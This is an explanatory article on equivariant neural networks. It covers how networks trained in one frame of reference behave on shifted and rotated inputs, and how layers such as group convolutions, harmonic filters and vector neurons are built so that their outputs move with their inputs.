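# Do neural networks trained in one frame of reference work on shifted and rotated inputs?

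## What does it mean for a network to work in a different frame of reference?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable constants. During training, a computer changes these constants until the function's outputs are close to the correct answers for a set of examples. When the examples describe things in space, such as the path of a vehicle or the atoms of a molecule, the network receives positions and directions as lists of numbers. These numbers depend on the frame of reference, which is the chosen origin and axes, so the same event can be described by different numbers in another frame. Researchers in robotics, chemistry, fluid dynamics and image recognition need to know whether a network trained in one frame still gives correct answers in another. Ordinary networks often do not, and researchers in one branch of machine learning design networks that do, called equivariant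 neural networks.

A layer is one step of a network's computation, and it turns one list of numbers into another. A weight is a constant by which the layer multiplies one of its inputs before adding up the products. A bias is a constant that the layer adds to that sum. An activation function is a fixed nonlinear function that the layer applies to each result, for example by replacing every negative number with zero. A convolution is a layer that slides one small grid of weights over a picture and computes the same weighted sum at every place. Lim and Nelson (2022), in *What is an equivariant neural network?*, write an ordinary layer as σ(Av + b), where v is the list of inputs, A the table of weights, b the biases and σ the activation function.

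### One throw, two cameras

Suppose that two depth cameras record a thrown ball in a hall, one from beside the door and one from beside the window. Each gives the ball's position in metres as three numbers (x, y, z). The height above the floor is z, while x and y run along the floor from the camera's own stand. At three moments, 0.2 seconds apart, the door camera records

(0, 4, 1.5), (1, 4, 2.3), (2, 4, 2.7)

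and the window camera records

(6, 0, 1.5), (6, 1, 2.3), (6, 2, 2.7).

Both cameras record the same ball on the same path, but the ball travels along x in the door camera's coordinates and along y in the window camera's. We can convert the door record into the window record by rotating every position a quarter-turn about the vertical, so that (x, y) becomes (−y, x), and then adding 10 to x. The quarter-turn is a rotation, and the addition is a translation, which shifts every position by the same amount. A rigid motion is a rotation, a translation, or both together. It takes a position p to Rp + t, where R is a rotation matrix and t is a fixed shift. It preserves distances between points, because t cancels when we subtract two positions and R doesn't change lengths.

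Villar, Hogg and colleagues (2023), in *Towards fully covariant machine learning*, distinguish two ways to interpret such a conversion. One can turn the axes and leave the ball's path where it is, or turn the path the opposite way and leave the axes. Both give the same numbers, provided that everything relevant turns with the path. For a ball, that includes gravity, which nobody can turn in a real hall.

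Rigid motions form a group, meaning a set of transformations that one can combine and undo. *Generalizing Convolutional Neural Networks for Equivariance to Lie Groups* (Finzi, Stanton and colleagues, 2020) explains the idea with rotations in the plane. Two rotations in a row make another rotation, a rotation by zero degrees changes nothing, and every rotation can be reversed. The formal definition also requires that (ab)c and a(bc) be the same transformation for any transformations a, b and c in the group. Mathematicians write SO(2) for the rotations in the plane, SO(3) for the rotations in space and SE(3) for all rigid motions in space.

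The orbit of an input is the set of inputs that a group's transformations can turn it into. Under rotation about the origin, the orbit of a point in the plane is a circle, and the point's distance from the origin determines which circle. The two records of the throw lie on the same orbit of SE(3). A record of a faster throw lies on a different orbit, because its successive positions are further apart and rigid motions don't change distances.

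### Outputs that move and outputs that stay

Let a network f take in the ball's last two positions and forecast the next one. If it works in both frames, then moving its inputs by a rigid motion g should move its forecast by the same g:

f(gx) = g f(x).

A function is equivariant if shifting or rotating its input shifts or rotates its output in the same way. Wang, Walters and Yu (2020) explain in *Incorporating Symmetry into Deep Dynamics Models for Improved Generalization* why a forecasting function should be equivariant. If a solution of the equations of motion is still a solution after it is shifted or rotated, then shifting or rotating the past must shift or rotate the future in the same way.

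Other tasks need the output to stay put. A network that names the object in front of the camera should answer "ball" wherever the ball is, so that

f(gx) = f(x).

A function is invariant if its output stays the same when its input is transformed. Worrall, Garbin and colleagues (2016), in *Harmonic Networks*, treat invariance as the special case of equivariance in which the output does not change. They also point out that the output need not change in the same way as the input, as long as each transformation of the input has a definite corresponding transformation of the output.

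The choice of group is a claim about the task, and it can be wrong. A picture of a 6 turned upside down looks like a 9, so a classifier that is invariant under every rotation in the plane has thrown away what separates the two digits. The thrown ball has a similar trap in it. Leave out air resistance and round gravity to 10 metres per second squared, and the correct forecast is twice the latest position, minus the position before, minus 0.4 metres of height. From the door camera's first two positions this gives

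2·(1, 4, 2.3) − (0, 4, 1.5) − (0, 0, 0.4) = (2, 4, 2.7),

and the window camera's numbers, put into the same formula, give (6, 2, 2.7), which is the same place in the hall. The formula is equivariant under translations and under turns about the vertical. Now tip the window camera onto its side. The ball still falls towards the floor, but z no longer measures height, and the formula subtracts 0.4 from the wrong number.

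No formula that uses only two positions can both forecast the path of a ball under gravity and be equivariant under all of SE(3). Rotating the frame about the straight line through the two positions leaves their coordinates unchanged, so the forecast must stay the same too. But an equivariant forecast must also rotate with the frame. A forecast can meet both requirements only if it lies on the line, and a ball under gravity leaves the line. A forecaster that is equivariant under all of SE(3) therefore needs the direction of gravity as a further input, which rotates along with the positions.

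Villar and colleagues tested this on a simulated pendulum made of two masses joined by springs. They added a vector of unknown direction to a model that was equivariant under rotations and reflections, and adjusted the vector during training. The learned vector was 0.00016 radians, about a hundredth of a degree, from the true direction of gravity.

### The moved-frame test

To test whether a network works in a new frame, researchers train it on data recorded in a single frame, freeze its parameters, and measure its error on held-out data from that frame. They then apply a rigid motion to every held-out input. They apply the same motion to the correct answers if those are positions, but leave them unchanged if they are names. Finally, they run the frozen network on the moved data and measure the error again.

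Vieira, Grassucci and colleagues (2023), in *Dual Quaternion Rotational and Translational Equivariance in 3D Rigid Motion Modelling*, tested this on a simulated trajectory of the Lorenz system, a set of three equations whose solutions trace a chaotic path in space. They generated 10,000 consecutive positions and used a tenth of them to train small networks to predict the next position from the previous two. They then ran the trained networks, without retraining, on four test sets: the original, a copy shifted by one random translation, a copy turned by one random rotation, and a copy with both changes.

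The error ratio is the error on the moved test set divided by the error on the original. In this experiment, the ordinary network had a mean squared error of 0.433 on the original positions and 4.648 on the translated ones, a ratio of about 10.7. Because these errors are squares, the typical error in distance grew by a factor of about 3.3, the square root of that ratio. To compare ratios from different experiments, one must know which kind of error each uses.

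Versions of the test differ in which orientations they leave out of training. *Using and Abusing Equivariance* (2023) describes training on upright handwritten digits and testing on rotated ones. Wang (2026), in *Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group*, trains on a wedge of orientations, such as those between 0 and 90 degrees, and rotates a single held-out test set into each of the others. Wang then divides the error in the worst unseen orientation by the error in the wedge. This ratio is a stricter measure than an average over random rotations.

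All of these tests fall outside the training distribution, which is how often, if ever, each kind of input occurs in the training data. If every throw the door camera recorded ran along x, with y near 4, then the training data contained no list of numbers like the window camera's, even if the throw itself was ordinary. *To Augment or Not to Augment?* (Lawrence, Hofgard and colleagues, 2025) gives the exact condition, that the versions of an input along its orbit are not equally likely. If they are equally likely, a rotated test set is another sample of the same data, and a good score on it is no evidence that the network works in new frames.

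Lawrence and colleagues also measure how far a dataset is from that even spread. They randomly rotate half of the examples and train a small network to tell which ones were rotated. An accuracy of 50 per cent means that rotation makes no detectable difference. If the only possible rotations are 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees and every original is upright, the best possible accuracy is 87.5 per cent, because a quarter of the "rotated" examples have turned by zero degrees. For arbitrary rotations in 3D, it is 100 per cent. They applied the measure to standard molecule and 3D-shape datasets, including QM9 and ModelNet40, and found all of them far from evenly spread. The cause can be physical, as with mugs that stand upright, or just a convention chosen by whoever stored the files, as with the axes of a crystal.

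Translations are harder than rotations to cover with training data in one respect, because no probability distribution can spread evenly over an unbounded space. For any training set, a large enough shift moves inputs outside the range it covers.

### The flat-error identity

For an exactly equivariant network one can work out the error ratio without running the test. Let y be the correct answer for the input x, and suppose that the correct answer for the moved input gx is gy. Then

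|f(gx) − gy| = |g f(x) − gy|, because f is equivariant,

|g f(x) − gy| = |f(x) − y|, because rigid motions preserve distance.

The error on each moved example equals the error on the original example, so the averages are equal and the ratio is exactly 1. This argument doesn't depend on the weights. Wang proves a version of it for networks that forecast in an internal code instead of in raw positions, and notes that it holds for any weights, before or after training. A ratio of 1 for such a network therefore mainly confirms that it was programmed correctly. Wang's measured ratios stayed within 0.2 per cent of 1, and the difference comes from rounding in the computer's arithmetic. Persistence, the forecast that nothing changes, is also exactly equivariant, so a ratio of 1 does not mean that the error is low.

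The identity depends on how one measures error. It holds for straight-line distance and for anything computed from that distance, such as its square. It fails if one adds up the errors along each axis. A miss of 1 metre along x counts as 1, but after a turn of 45 degrees the same miss is about 0.71 metres along each axis and counts as 1.41. It also fails for enlargements, since doubling every length doubles the error. If the output is a name, the error doesn't involve distance, and an invariant network is right exactly as often as before because it gives the moved input the same name.

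Many networks are equivariant only approximately. Wang, Walters and Yu measure the shortfall as the difference between f(gx) and g f(x), the equivariance error. By the triangle inequality,

|f(gx) − gy| ≤ |f(gx) − g f(x)| + |f(x) − y|,

so the error on a moved input can exceed the original error by at most the equivariance error. A forecaster that misses by 2 centimetres in its own frame and has an equivariance error of 1 centimetre can miss by no more than 3 after the move, an error ratio of at most 1.5.

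### Moving the scene, one object or the viewer

So far, we have moved the whole scene at once. Suppose instead that we move only the ball, two metres closer to a wall. The ball may now hit the wall and bounce, in which case shifting the old forecast by two metres gives the wrong result. No single rigid motion relates the two scenes, so equivariance under SE(3) implies nothing about how the forecast should change.

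Robots meet this problem whenever they handle more than one object. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Phase-Conditioned Affordance Fields for SE(3)-Equivariant Visuomotor Policies*, give the example of hanging a cup on a rack. A common design measures all positions from the robot's gripper, which cancels any translation that the gripper and the objects share. But if the cup moves by u and the gripper by v, the cup's coordinates change by u − v, and the rack's coordinates change by a different amount if the rack has not moved with the cup. *Rotationally Equivariant 3D Object Detection* (2022) reports the same limit for an earlier single-object network, which is equivariant to rotations of the entire input but cannot handle objects that rotate separately within a scene. Sometimes the output should depend on how an object is oriented relative to its surroundings. *Co-Attentive Equivariant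 Neural Networks* (2019) shows a blurred street picture in which people mistake a car for a pedestrian because cars do not normally appear at that angle in a street.

If a camera rolls about its line of sight, the picture turns in its plane. In the polar coordinates Worrall and colleagues use, the brightness F(r, φ) at distance r and angle φ becomes F(r, φ − θ) after a turn by θ. Apart from cropped corners and some blurring between pixels, the turned picture contains what the original contained, and a computer can make one from the other. If the camera instead moves around a mug, the handle disappears, the far side comes into view, and near things shift across the picture more than distant ones. This is still a rigid motion in full 3D coordinates, but it is not a transformation of the image, because the front view does not contain the pixels of the back. A test of viewpoint therefore needs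 new photographs or a 3D model to render. *Every9D-22M* (2026), which introduces a large dataset of everyday objects, found a strong viewpoint bias in the existing training datasets that record how real objects are oriented.

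## Why does an ordinary network fail when the frame moves?

An ordinary network fails in a new frame because data from one frame don't fully determine its weights. Many settings of the weights fit those data equally well but give different outputs on data from another frame. Which of these settings training reaches depends on the starting weights and the training method as well as the task. A single layer with four weights can show how this happens.

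### Doubling a vector

Suppose a layer must learn to double a vector in the plane. It has no biases or activation function, only a 2-by-2 table of weights W = [[q, r], [s, u]], which turns the input (x, y) into (qx + ry, sx + uy). Every training vector lies on the x-axis, so y is always 0 and the weights that multiply it, r and u, have no effect on the training error.

Gradient descent, the standard training method, changes each weight in small steps, in proportion to how fast the error falls as that weight changes. For the training vector (1, 0), whose correct answer is (2, 0), the squared error is (q − 2)² + s². If all four weights start at zero and the step size is 0.1, the first step raises q to 0.4, the second raises it to 0.72, and each later step closes a fifth of the remaining gap to 2. s stays at 0 because that is already its correct value, and r and u stay at 0 because the error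 does not depend on them. Training therefore ends with W = [[2, 0], [0, 0]].

| Angle of the input | Input | Correct answer | Trained layer's answer | Distance between them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | (1, 0) | (2, 0) | (2, 0) | 0 |
| 30° | (0.87, 0.5) | (1.73, 1) | (1.73, 0) | 1 |
| 90° | (0, 1) | (0, 2) | (0, 0) | 2 |

The layer makes no error on the x-axis, but its error grows as the input turns away from that axis. Over all angles, its mean squared error is 2, compared with 1 for a function that returns its input unchanged.

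The correct matrix, [[2, 0], [0, 2]], fits the training vectors equally well, but gradient descent starting from zero does not reach it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that the weights can move only in directions determined by the training inputs. If training from zero reaches an exact fit, it reaches the one with the smallest sum of squared weights. That sum is 4 for the matrix above and 8 for the correct one. A small penalty on large weights, a common addition to training, favours the same wrong matrix.

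Starting from other weights does not help either. *Implicit Bias of (Stochastic) Gradient Descent on Deep Linear Diagonal Networks* (2026) proves that if gradient descent on a single layer converges to an exact fit, that fit is the one nearest the starting weights. If r started at 0.3 and u at −0.5, they would still have those values after training, and the layer would turn (0, 1) into (0.3, −0.5).

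Now require the layer to be equivariant under rotation, which for a matrix means that WR = RW for every rotation R. Let J = [[0, −1], [1, 0]] be the quarter-turn. Multiplying out gives

WJ = [[r, −q], [u, −s]] and JW = [[−s, −u], [q, r]].

These are equal only if u = q and r = −s. So the matrix must have the form aI + bJ = [[a, −b], [b, a]], where I is the identity matrix and a and b are any numbers. This form is also sufficient, because a rotation by θ is cos θ I + sin θ J, and I and J give the same product in either order. *A Wigner-Eckart Theorem for Group Equivariant Convolution Kernels* (2020) derives the same set of matrices and describes them as scaled rotations.

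An equivariant layer turns (1, 0) into (a, b). The correct answer is (2, 0), so training sets a = 2 and b = 0. The layer then doubles vectors at every angle, although it was trained on only one angle.

The data alone could not justify that conclusion, because the matrix [[2, 0], [0, 1]], which stretches vectors along x only, also fits every training vector. If the real task had been to stretch along x only, the equivariant layer would have been wrong about (0, 1) despite having zero training error.

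### Shifting two positions

For translations, consider a forecast made from an earlier position p1 and a later position p2:

w1 p1 + w2 p2 + b,

where w1 and w2 are weights and b is now a bias. If we add the same shift t to both positions, the forecast changes by (w1 + w2)t. The correct answer changes by t, so translation equivariance requires w1 + w2 = 1. The formula for the thrown ball meets this condition with weights of −1 and 2, and persistence meets it with 0 and 1. If the weights add up to 0.9 instead, a shift of 100 metres moves the forecast by only 90 metres and adds an error of 10 metres. A shift of a kilometre adds 100.

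A network can fit its training data perfectly even if its weights don't add up to 1, because the bias can make up the difference. Suppose every throw the door camera records runs along y = 4, and we train a separate forecast for the y-coordinate. The training data then impose a single condition, 4w1 + 4w2 + b = 4. Weights that add up to 0.9 satisfy it if the bias is 0.4, as do weights that add up to zero if the bias is 4. Gradient descent from zero converges to the solution with the smallest sum of squares, which is w1 = w2 = 16/33 and b = 4/33. These weights add up to about 0.97, so moving the camera's origin by 100 metres along y adds an error of about 3 metres.

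The window camera's numbers show a larger fault. The first two y-values are 0 and 1 and the third is 2, but the trained formula predicts 16/33 + 4/33, or about 0.61, for the third. It has learned to average the first two positions, which works for a coordinate that never changes.

The condition on the sum applies beyond this formula. Villar, Hogg and colleagues (2021) prove in *Scalars are universal* that any function from positions to a position that is equivariant under rotations, reflections and translations can be written as a weighted sum of its inputs, with weights that add up to 1. The weights can depend on the distances between the input points, which a rigid motion leaves unchanged.

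If a linear formula's output should stay the same when every coordinate shifts by the same amount, its weights must add up to zero. The textbook chapter *Input Data & Equivariances* gives the example of such a formula that predicts the energy of butane from the 42 coordinates of its 14 atoms. Subtracting 10 from every coordinate changes the prediction by −10 times the sum of the weights, although the molecule's energy stays the same. The chapter also runs a small nonlinear network with random weights on butane. Rotating the molecule by 45 degrees changes the output from −8.26 to −8.55. Because the network is untrained, neither number is a real energy, but the difference shows that such a network has no rotational invariance to begin with and that any invariance must come from training.

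### Beyond the training data in a deep network

A deep network that uses ReLU (rectified linear unit), the activation function that replaces negative numbers with zero, is nonlinear overall but linear within each of many regions of its input space. Each unit in the network computes a weighted sum and applies ReLU to it. As long as no unit's sum changes sign, the whole network acts as one matrix plus one bias. When a sum crosses zero, the input enters a new region and the network switches to another matrix.

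Training moves the boundaries of these regions to where the data are curved. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) trained small ReLU networks to compute x² for x between −3 and 3. When they raised the number of training points from 5 to 150, the number of bends the networks used rose only from 10 to 12, but the error fell from 0.399 to 0.052, mainly because the bends were better placed. Outside the interval, there are no training data to determine where bends should go, so a network whose slope is about 6 at x = 3 continues along the line 6x − 9. This gives 27 instead of 36 at x = 6, and 171 instead of 900 at x = 30.

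Networks with other activation functions fail differently. In the same study, a network with sigmoid activations, which level off for large inputs, flattened out near 20 on one side and 23 on the other. A network with GELU, a smooth function similar to ReLU, gave about 1,100 at x = 200, where the correct answer is 40,000.

Straight-line continuation would do no harm if the task were linear and the network had learned the right slopes. Doubling a vector is linear, so the question is whether the data determine the slopes in every direction. In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) found that, outside the training data, a straight line accounted for more than 99 per cent of the variation in ReLU networks' predictions along directions from the origin. They also proved that very wide two-layer networks learn a linear task correctly everywhere, given enough training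 data covering all directions. In their experiments, the error was much larger when one input had the same value in every training example, as the y-coordinate does when all the training vectors lie on the x-axis.

The networks also did poorly when some inputs were always positive in training. A plain matrix doesn't have this problem, because once it doubles (1, 0) it must also double (−1, 0), but a ReLU network can have different slopes on the two sides of zero. To learn to double vectors in the plane, the equivariant layer needs one training vector and the unconstrained matrix needs two. The theorem of Xu and colleagues for very wide ReLU networks uses four, one in each direction along each axis.

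The unlearned slopes can be large. The gradient of the error with respect to a first-layer weight is proportional to the input that the weight multiplies, so if z is zero in every training example, gradient descent never changes the first-layer weights on z, however many layers follow. These weights keep their random starting values and add arbitrary amounts to every unit when z is not zero. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, 2023) gives a lower bound on the resulting slope for two-layer classifiers in which only the first layer learns. If there are 300 inputs, the data are zero in 100 of the 300 directions, and half of the units are active, the output's slope in those 100 directions is at least 0.29 with a probability of about 99.8 per cent.

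They also show that smaller starting weights, or a penalty on large weights, reduce these slopes. This helps a classifier if the missing directions don't affect the answer, but in a new frame they usually do. In the doubling example, the layer had a slope of zero along y, and its error was as large as the correct answer.

Some networks' predictions level off instead of continuing along a straight line. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) studied networks with many inputs, mostly image classifiers, on eight datasets. As the test inputs became less like the training data, the predictions tended to drift towards a constant, close to the best single answer possible without looking at the input. The researchers saw this effect when they rotated handwritten digits further and further from upright. Unfamiliar inputs produced smaller numbers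 in the later layers, so the biases came to dominate the output. The pattern had exceptions, including inputs deliberately altered to mislead the network.

Rocha and colleagues reconcile the two findings by distinguishing between types of network. Straight-line growth occurs in networks with few inputs, unbounded outputs and no normalisation (a step that rescales the numbers inside a network). Networks that forecast positions are often like this. Networks that drift to a constant do no better on the moved-frame test. A constant position forecast is equivalent to weights that add up to zero, so a shift of 100 metres adds an error of 100 metres. A digit classifier that always gives the same answer is perfectly invariant, but its answer contains no information about the digit.

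Building a symmetry into the network removes this problem only for the transformations in its symmetry group. A rotation-equivariant ReLU network trained on slow throws gives consistent forecasts for slow throws in every direction, but a much faster throw is still outside its training data, where the network's slopes may be wrong.

### Training in a plane and testing in space

Boittier and Meuwly (2026), in *Efficient, Equivariant Predictions of Distributed Charge Models*, ran a small experiment very similar to the doubling example. The paper is mainly about a network that represents the electric field around a molecule by a few point charges near each atom. To explain why they made the network equivariant, they set a simpler task of predicting a scaled vector from each of three given points to the centre of mass.

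In one experiment, two networks were trained on points in the xy-plane and validated on points in arbitrary 3D orientations. One was an ordinary feed-forward network with three layers and a hidden size of 21 (21 numbers in each intermediate step), and the other was an equivariant network with two layers and a feature size of 3. (Equivariant layers for deep networks need more than the form aI + bJ, and the next section explains how to build them.) The two performed comparably on the training data, though the equivariant network reached a considerably lower error. On the rotated data, the ordinary network's error stayed high, while the equivariant network's error was about the same as in training.

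The task is easy. For equal masses, the vector from the first point to the centre is −2/3 of the first position plus 1/3 of each of the others, so one matrix could compute it exactly. The weights add up to zero, so the output does not change when all three points shift together. The ordinary network had enough capacity for this, but every z input in its training data was zero, and so was the z part of every correct answer. A network that always gives zero for z fits such data perfectly but fails once the triangle tilts out of the plane.

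The two networks differ in size and design as well as in symmetry, so comparing their training errors does not isolate the effect of equivariance. Comparing each network's errors in the plane with its own errors in space is more informative.

Boittier and Meuwly report their results as loss curves. *Tetracubes (shape classification)*, a tutorial for E3x, a software library for equivariant networks, reports percentages for a similar experiment. The networks learn to identify eight shapes, each made of four joined cubes. The 1,000 training examples show each shape in one fixed orientation, with a little noise. An ordinary network and an equivariant one both reached 100 per cent accuracy on new examples in those orientations. On randomly rotated shapes, the ordinary network did no better than the 12.5 per cent expected from guessing, while the equivariant network gave the same answers as before.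 Both networks first moved each shape's centre to the origin, so a shift could not have hurt either of them, and the drop in accuracy came entirely from rotation.

The ordinary network in Boittier and Meuwly's experiment did eventually learn the task when trained on randomly rotated examples. A later section discusses the limits of this remedy, called augmentation. They call their example "extremely contrived", but the bias it illustrates can arise unintentionally in real chemical data. Quantum chemistry software commonly rotates each molecule into a standard orientation, aligned with its principal axes of inertia, before storing the coordinates. A network trained on those files may get no examples in any other orientation.

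## How can a network be built so that its outputs move with its inputs?

The usual way to build an equivariant network is to make every layer equivariant, because a chain of equivariant layers is itself equivariant. Suppose a network applies f1, then f2, then f3. If we transform the input by g, we can move g outwards through one layer at a time:

f3(f2(f1(gx))) = f3(f2(g f1(x))) = f3(g f2(f1(x))) = g f3(f2(f1(x))).

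*3D-Rotation-Equivariant Quaternion Neural Networks* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) uses this argument to convert existing networks for point clouds (sets of points in space, such as a laser scan) layer by layer. It lists the standard layers that do not commute with rotation, including convolution with a bias, ReLU and max-pooling (which keeps the largest of several numbers). A single such layer can stop the whole network from being equivariant, because if f2 is not equivariant, g cannot pass through it, and f3 generally does not restore equivariance.

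The transformation can take a different form at each layer. For example, rotating the input may reorder a list of numbers inside the network, or multiply those numbers by a constant, as long as we design the next layer for that form.

### Translations

If a network receives only differences between positions, a shift of the whole scene cancels and the output cannot change. To make the output move with the input, we can subtract a reference point, run an ordinary network f, and add the point back. With the average position m as the reference point, the result is

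f(x1 − m, ..., xn − m) + m.

A shift by t turns m into m + t and does not change the differences, so the result moves by exactly t. *Frame Averaging for Invariant and Equivariant Network Design* (Puny, Atzmon and colleagues, 2021) gives a one-dimensional version of this as its simplest example. The method is exact for shifts of any size and needs only a few additions. If f is the linear forecast from the previous section, the weights on the original positions now add up to 1, whatever values training gives w1 and w2.

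In an image, a position is a place in a grid and not a number that we can subtract. Convolution deals with translations by using the same weights at every place. For a picture f and a filter ψ (the small grid of weights), the output at place x is

Σ f(y) ψ(y − x), summed over all pixels y.

Shifting the picture by t replaces f(y) with f(y − t). Renaming the summation variable then gives the old output at x − t, so the output has also shifted by t. This holds for whole-pixel shifts, except near the edges of the picture. *Group Equivariant Convolutional Networks* (Cohen and Welling, 2016) gives this derivation and then repeats it for rotations, where the output does not generally rotate with the picture. Applying a filter to a rotated picture gives the same result as turning the filter the opposite way, applying it to the original picture, and then rotating the output. This differs from rotating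 the original output unless the filter looks the same after the turn.

### Why activation functions are the difficulty

We can make a linear layer equivariant by restricting its weights, as with the matrices aI + bJ in the doubling example. But a chain of linear layers is still linear, so a useful network needs activation functions between them, and the common ones do not commute with rotation. For example, ReLU replaces negative entries with zero. If we rotate the vector (3, 4) by the quarter-turn that takes (x, y) to (−y, x), we get (−4, 3), and ReLU then gives (0, 3). If we apply ReLU first, (3, 4) is unchanged, and rotating it gives (−4, 3).

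| Activation | Activate, then turn | Turn, then activate |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU on each coordinate | (−4, 3) | (0, 3) |
| Shorten the vector by 1, keeping its direction | (−3.2, 2.4) | (−3.2, 2.4) |

ReLU fails because it treats positive and negative coordinates differently, and the sign of a coordinate depends on where the axes point. Shortening works because the length of a vector doesn't depend on the axes. In general, let h be any function of length. Since |Rv| = |v| for every rotation R,

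h(|Rv|) Rv = R (h(|v|) v).

Equivariant networks use many activations that multiply a vector v by an invariant number. Shen and colleagues multiply v by |v|/max(|v|, c), which leaves vectors longer than c unchanged and shrinks shorter ones. *Complex-Valued GNNs for Distributed Basis-Invariant Control of Planar Systems* (Honor, Abdelnaby and Leahy, 2026) applies tanh, a smooth function that levels off at 1, to the vector's length. A gated activation multiplies the vector by σ(s), where s is a separate invariant number that the network computes and σ is an ordinary activation function.

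Biases cause the same problem. Adding the fixed vector (1, 0) doubles the length of (1, 0) but reduces (−1, 0) to zero, so a bias's effect depends on the frame. Honor and colleagues therefore add their bias to each vector's length, while Shen and colleagues remove the bias. Shen and colleagues also change max-pooling so that it keeps the longest vector instead of the largest value of each coordinate.

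One might hope to find some other function that works on each number separately, since such pointwise activations are fast and easy to train. Pacini, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *A Characterization Theorem for Equivariant Networks with Point-wise Activations*, work out every case in which this is possible, for exact equivariance and finite lists of features. Leaving aside functions whose graph is a straight line, the possibilities are:

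- Any continuous function commutes with matrices that only reorder the numbers.
- An odd function, meaning one with f(−x) = −f(x), also commutes with matrices that reorder the numbers and flip some signs. tanh is an example.
- A function made of two straight pieces that meet at zero, such as ReLU, commutes with matrices that reorder the numbers and multiply them by positive constants.
- Two more families contain functions that satisfy f(bx) = b f(x) for one particular number b, and they commute with matrices that reorder the numbers and multiply them by powers of b, with or without sign changes.

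Applying tanh to each coordinate commutes with a quarter-turn of the plane, because the turn just swaps the coordinates and flips one sign. But a 45-degree turn mixes the coordinates, and no pointwise activation commutes with it.

The theorem implies that a network with pointwise activations can be exactly equivariant under all rotations only if it is invariant. As the input turns gradually from 0 to 90 degrees, the matrix that acts on the network's features must also change gradually. But for a group like SO(2) or SO(3), the theorem permits only matrices that reorder numbers and flip signs, up to a change of scale, and these cannot change gradually. The matrix must therefore stay as it was at 0 degrees, where it leaves the features unchanged. Such a network could classify an object but could not predict its direction of motion, because that direction turns with the input.

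Designers avoid this problem by restricting the group to finitely many rotations, using activations that act on whole vectors, or standardising the input of an ordinary network.

### Group convolution

Cohen and Welling restrict the group to quarter-turns combined with whole-pixel shifts, a group called p4. Their first layer applies each filter in all four orientations:

F(x, r) = Σ f(y) ψ(r⁻¹(y − x)), summed over all pixels y,

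where x is a place in the picture and r is one of the four rotations.

Suppose a filter has weight 1 on the pixel to the right of its centre and 0 elsewhere. Its four orientations pick out the pixels to the right, above, to the left and below. If a pixel's right neighbour has brightness 1 and its other neighbours have brightness 0, the four outputs there are (1, 0, 0, 0). If we turn the picture anticlockwise by 90 degrees about that pixel, the bright neighbour is above and the outputs are (0, 1, 0, 0). The turn only moves the numbers one step along the list, so ReLU and every other pointwise activation commute with this reordering.

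From the second layer on, the input has a value for each place and each rotation, so the filters need both coordinates as well. If g and h stand for combinations of a shift and a rotation, the layer computes

Σ F(h) κ(g⁻¹h), summed over all h,

where κ is the filter. The weight depends only on g⁻¹h, the pose of h relative to g. Transforming the input by u replaces F(h) with F(u⁻¹h), and renaming the variable gives the old output at u⁻¹g, as with ordinary convolution. A filter in this layer can respond to a vertical edge at the right-hand end of a horizontal one, and it then responds equally to that corner in all four orientations.

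To make the final output invariant, the network takes the largest or the average of the four values at the end. Doing this after every layer would discard the relative orientation of an object's parts. In an example from Worrall and colleagues, a detector that is invariant at every layer could not distinguish a normal butterfly from one with its wings at an impossible angle.

Group convolution is exact for p4 because a quarter-turn moves pixels exactly onto other pixels, although later downsampling can make it inexact. It takes about as much computation as an ordinary convolution with the enlarged set of filters. Cohen and Welling halve the number of filters to keep the number of weights the same. Each layer then produces twice as many output grids as an ordinary layer and needs about four times as many multiplications.

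*A General Theory of Equivariant CNNs on Homogeneous Spaces* (2018) classifies networks of this kind by their group, including those for 60-degree turns, 3D grids and the sphere. In the plane, a network can handle more angles if its time and memory grow in proportion to the number of angles. In 3D there is a limit, because apart from groups built around a single axis, the only finite rotation groups are those of the Platonic solids (Lippmann and Hamprecht, *Rotational Equivariance in Machine Learning*, 2026). The largest of these, the rotations of the icosahedron, has 60 members, so no finite group comes arbitrarily close to SO(3).

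### Filters for every angle in the plane

Worrall and colleagues cover all angles by restricting the shape of the filters instead of copying them. Their Harmonic Networks use complex numbers. We can picture a complex number as an arrow in the plane, with a length and an angle called the phase. Multiplying it by e^(iθ) turns the arrow by θ. Each filter has the form

W(r, φ) = R(r) e^(i(mφ + β)),

where r and φ are the distance and direction from the filter's centre. Training sets the function R and the angle β. The whole number m, called the rotation order, stays fixed. If the patch of picture under the filter turns by θ, the response gets multiplied by e^(imθ).

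Suppose β = 0 and the patch is black except for one bright point at 30 degrees. With m = 1, the response is an arrow at 30 degrees. If the patch turns by 60 degrees, the point moves to 90 degrees and so does the arrow. With m = 2, the arrow moves from 60 to 180 degrees, twice as far as the patch. With m = 0, the arrow doesn't move, so the response is invariant.

When one filter follows another, their rotation orders add, so an order of 1 followed by an order of −1 gives an invariant output. The network may only add responses with the same total order, because the sum of arrows that turn at different rates does not turn at a fixed rate. Worrall and colleagues therefore keep a separate stream of features for each order, and usually use only orders 0 and 1. Their version of ReLU adds a bias to the arrow's length, replaces a negative result with zero, and leaves the phase unchanged.

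This construction covers translations and all rotations in the plane, and it is exact for a continuous image. On pixels it is approximate, and the network slightly blurs the input to each layer to reduce the error. Handling more angles takes no more computation, but each filter is less flexible because it can vary with direction only at the rate its order allows. Worrall and colleagues argue that this restriction loses little because the filters of ordinary image networks contain little fine detail.

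### Vectors as features in 3D

According to Lippmann and Hamprecht, the earliest way to make a network exactly rotation-invariant was to feed it only distances and angles. Its layers can then be ordinary ones, but they cannot pass directions to one another.

*Vector Neurons* (Litany, Duan and colleagues, 2021) preserves information about direction by replacing each number inside the network with a 3D vector. If a layer receives C vectors as the rows of a table V, it outputs WV, where W is a table of ordinary weights. *VN-Transformer* (2022) proves in one line that this layer is equivariant. Rotating all the vectors multiplies V on the right by a matrix R, and W(VR) = (WV)R, so the output rotates with the input.

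Such a layer can only add multiples of whole vectors. In the plane, the form aI + bJ also allowed a quarter-turn, J, but in space a turn about one axis does not commute with turns about the others, so only multiples of I remain. A layer from ten vectors to ten vectors has 100 weights, compared with 900 for an ordinary layer with 30 inputs and 30 outputs. Its outputs rotate exactly with its inputs for every rotation in SO(3), and subtracting the average position handles translations.

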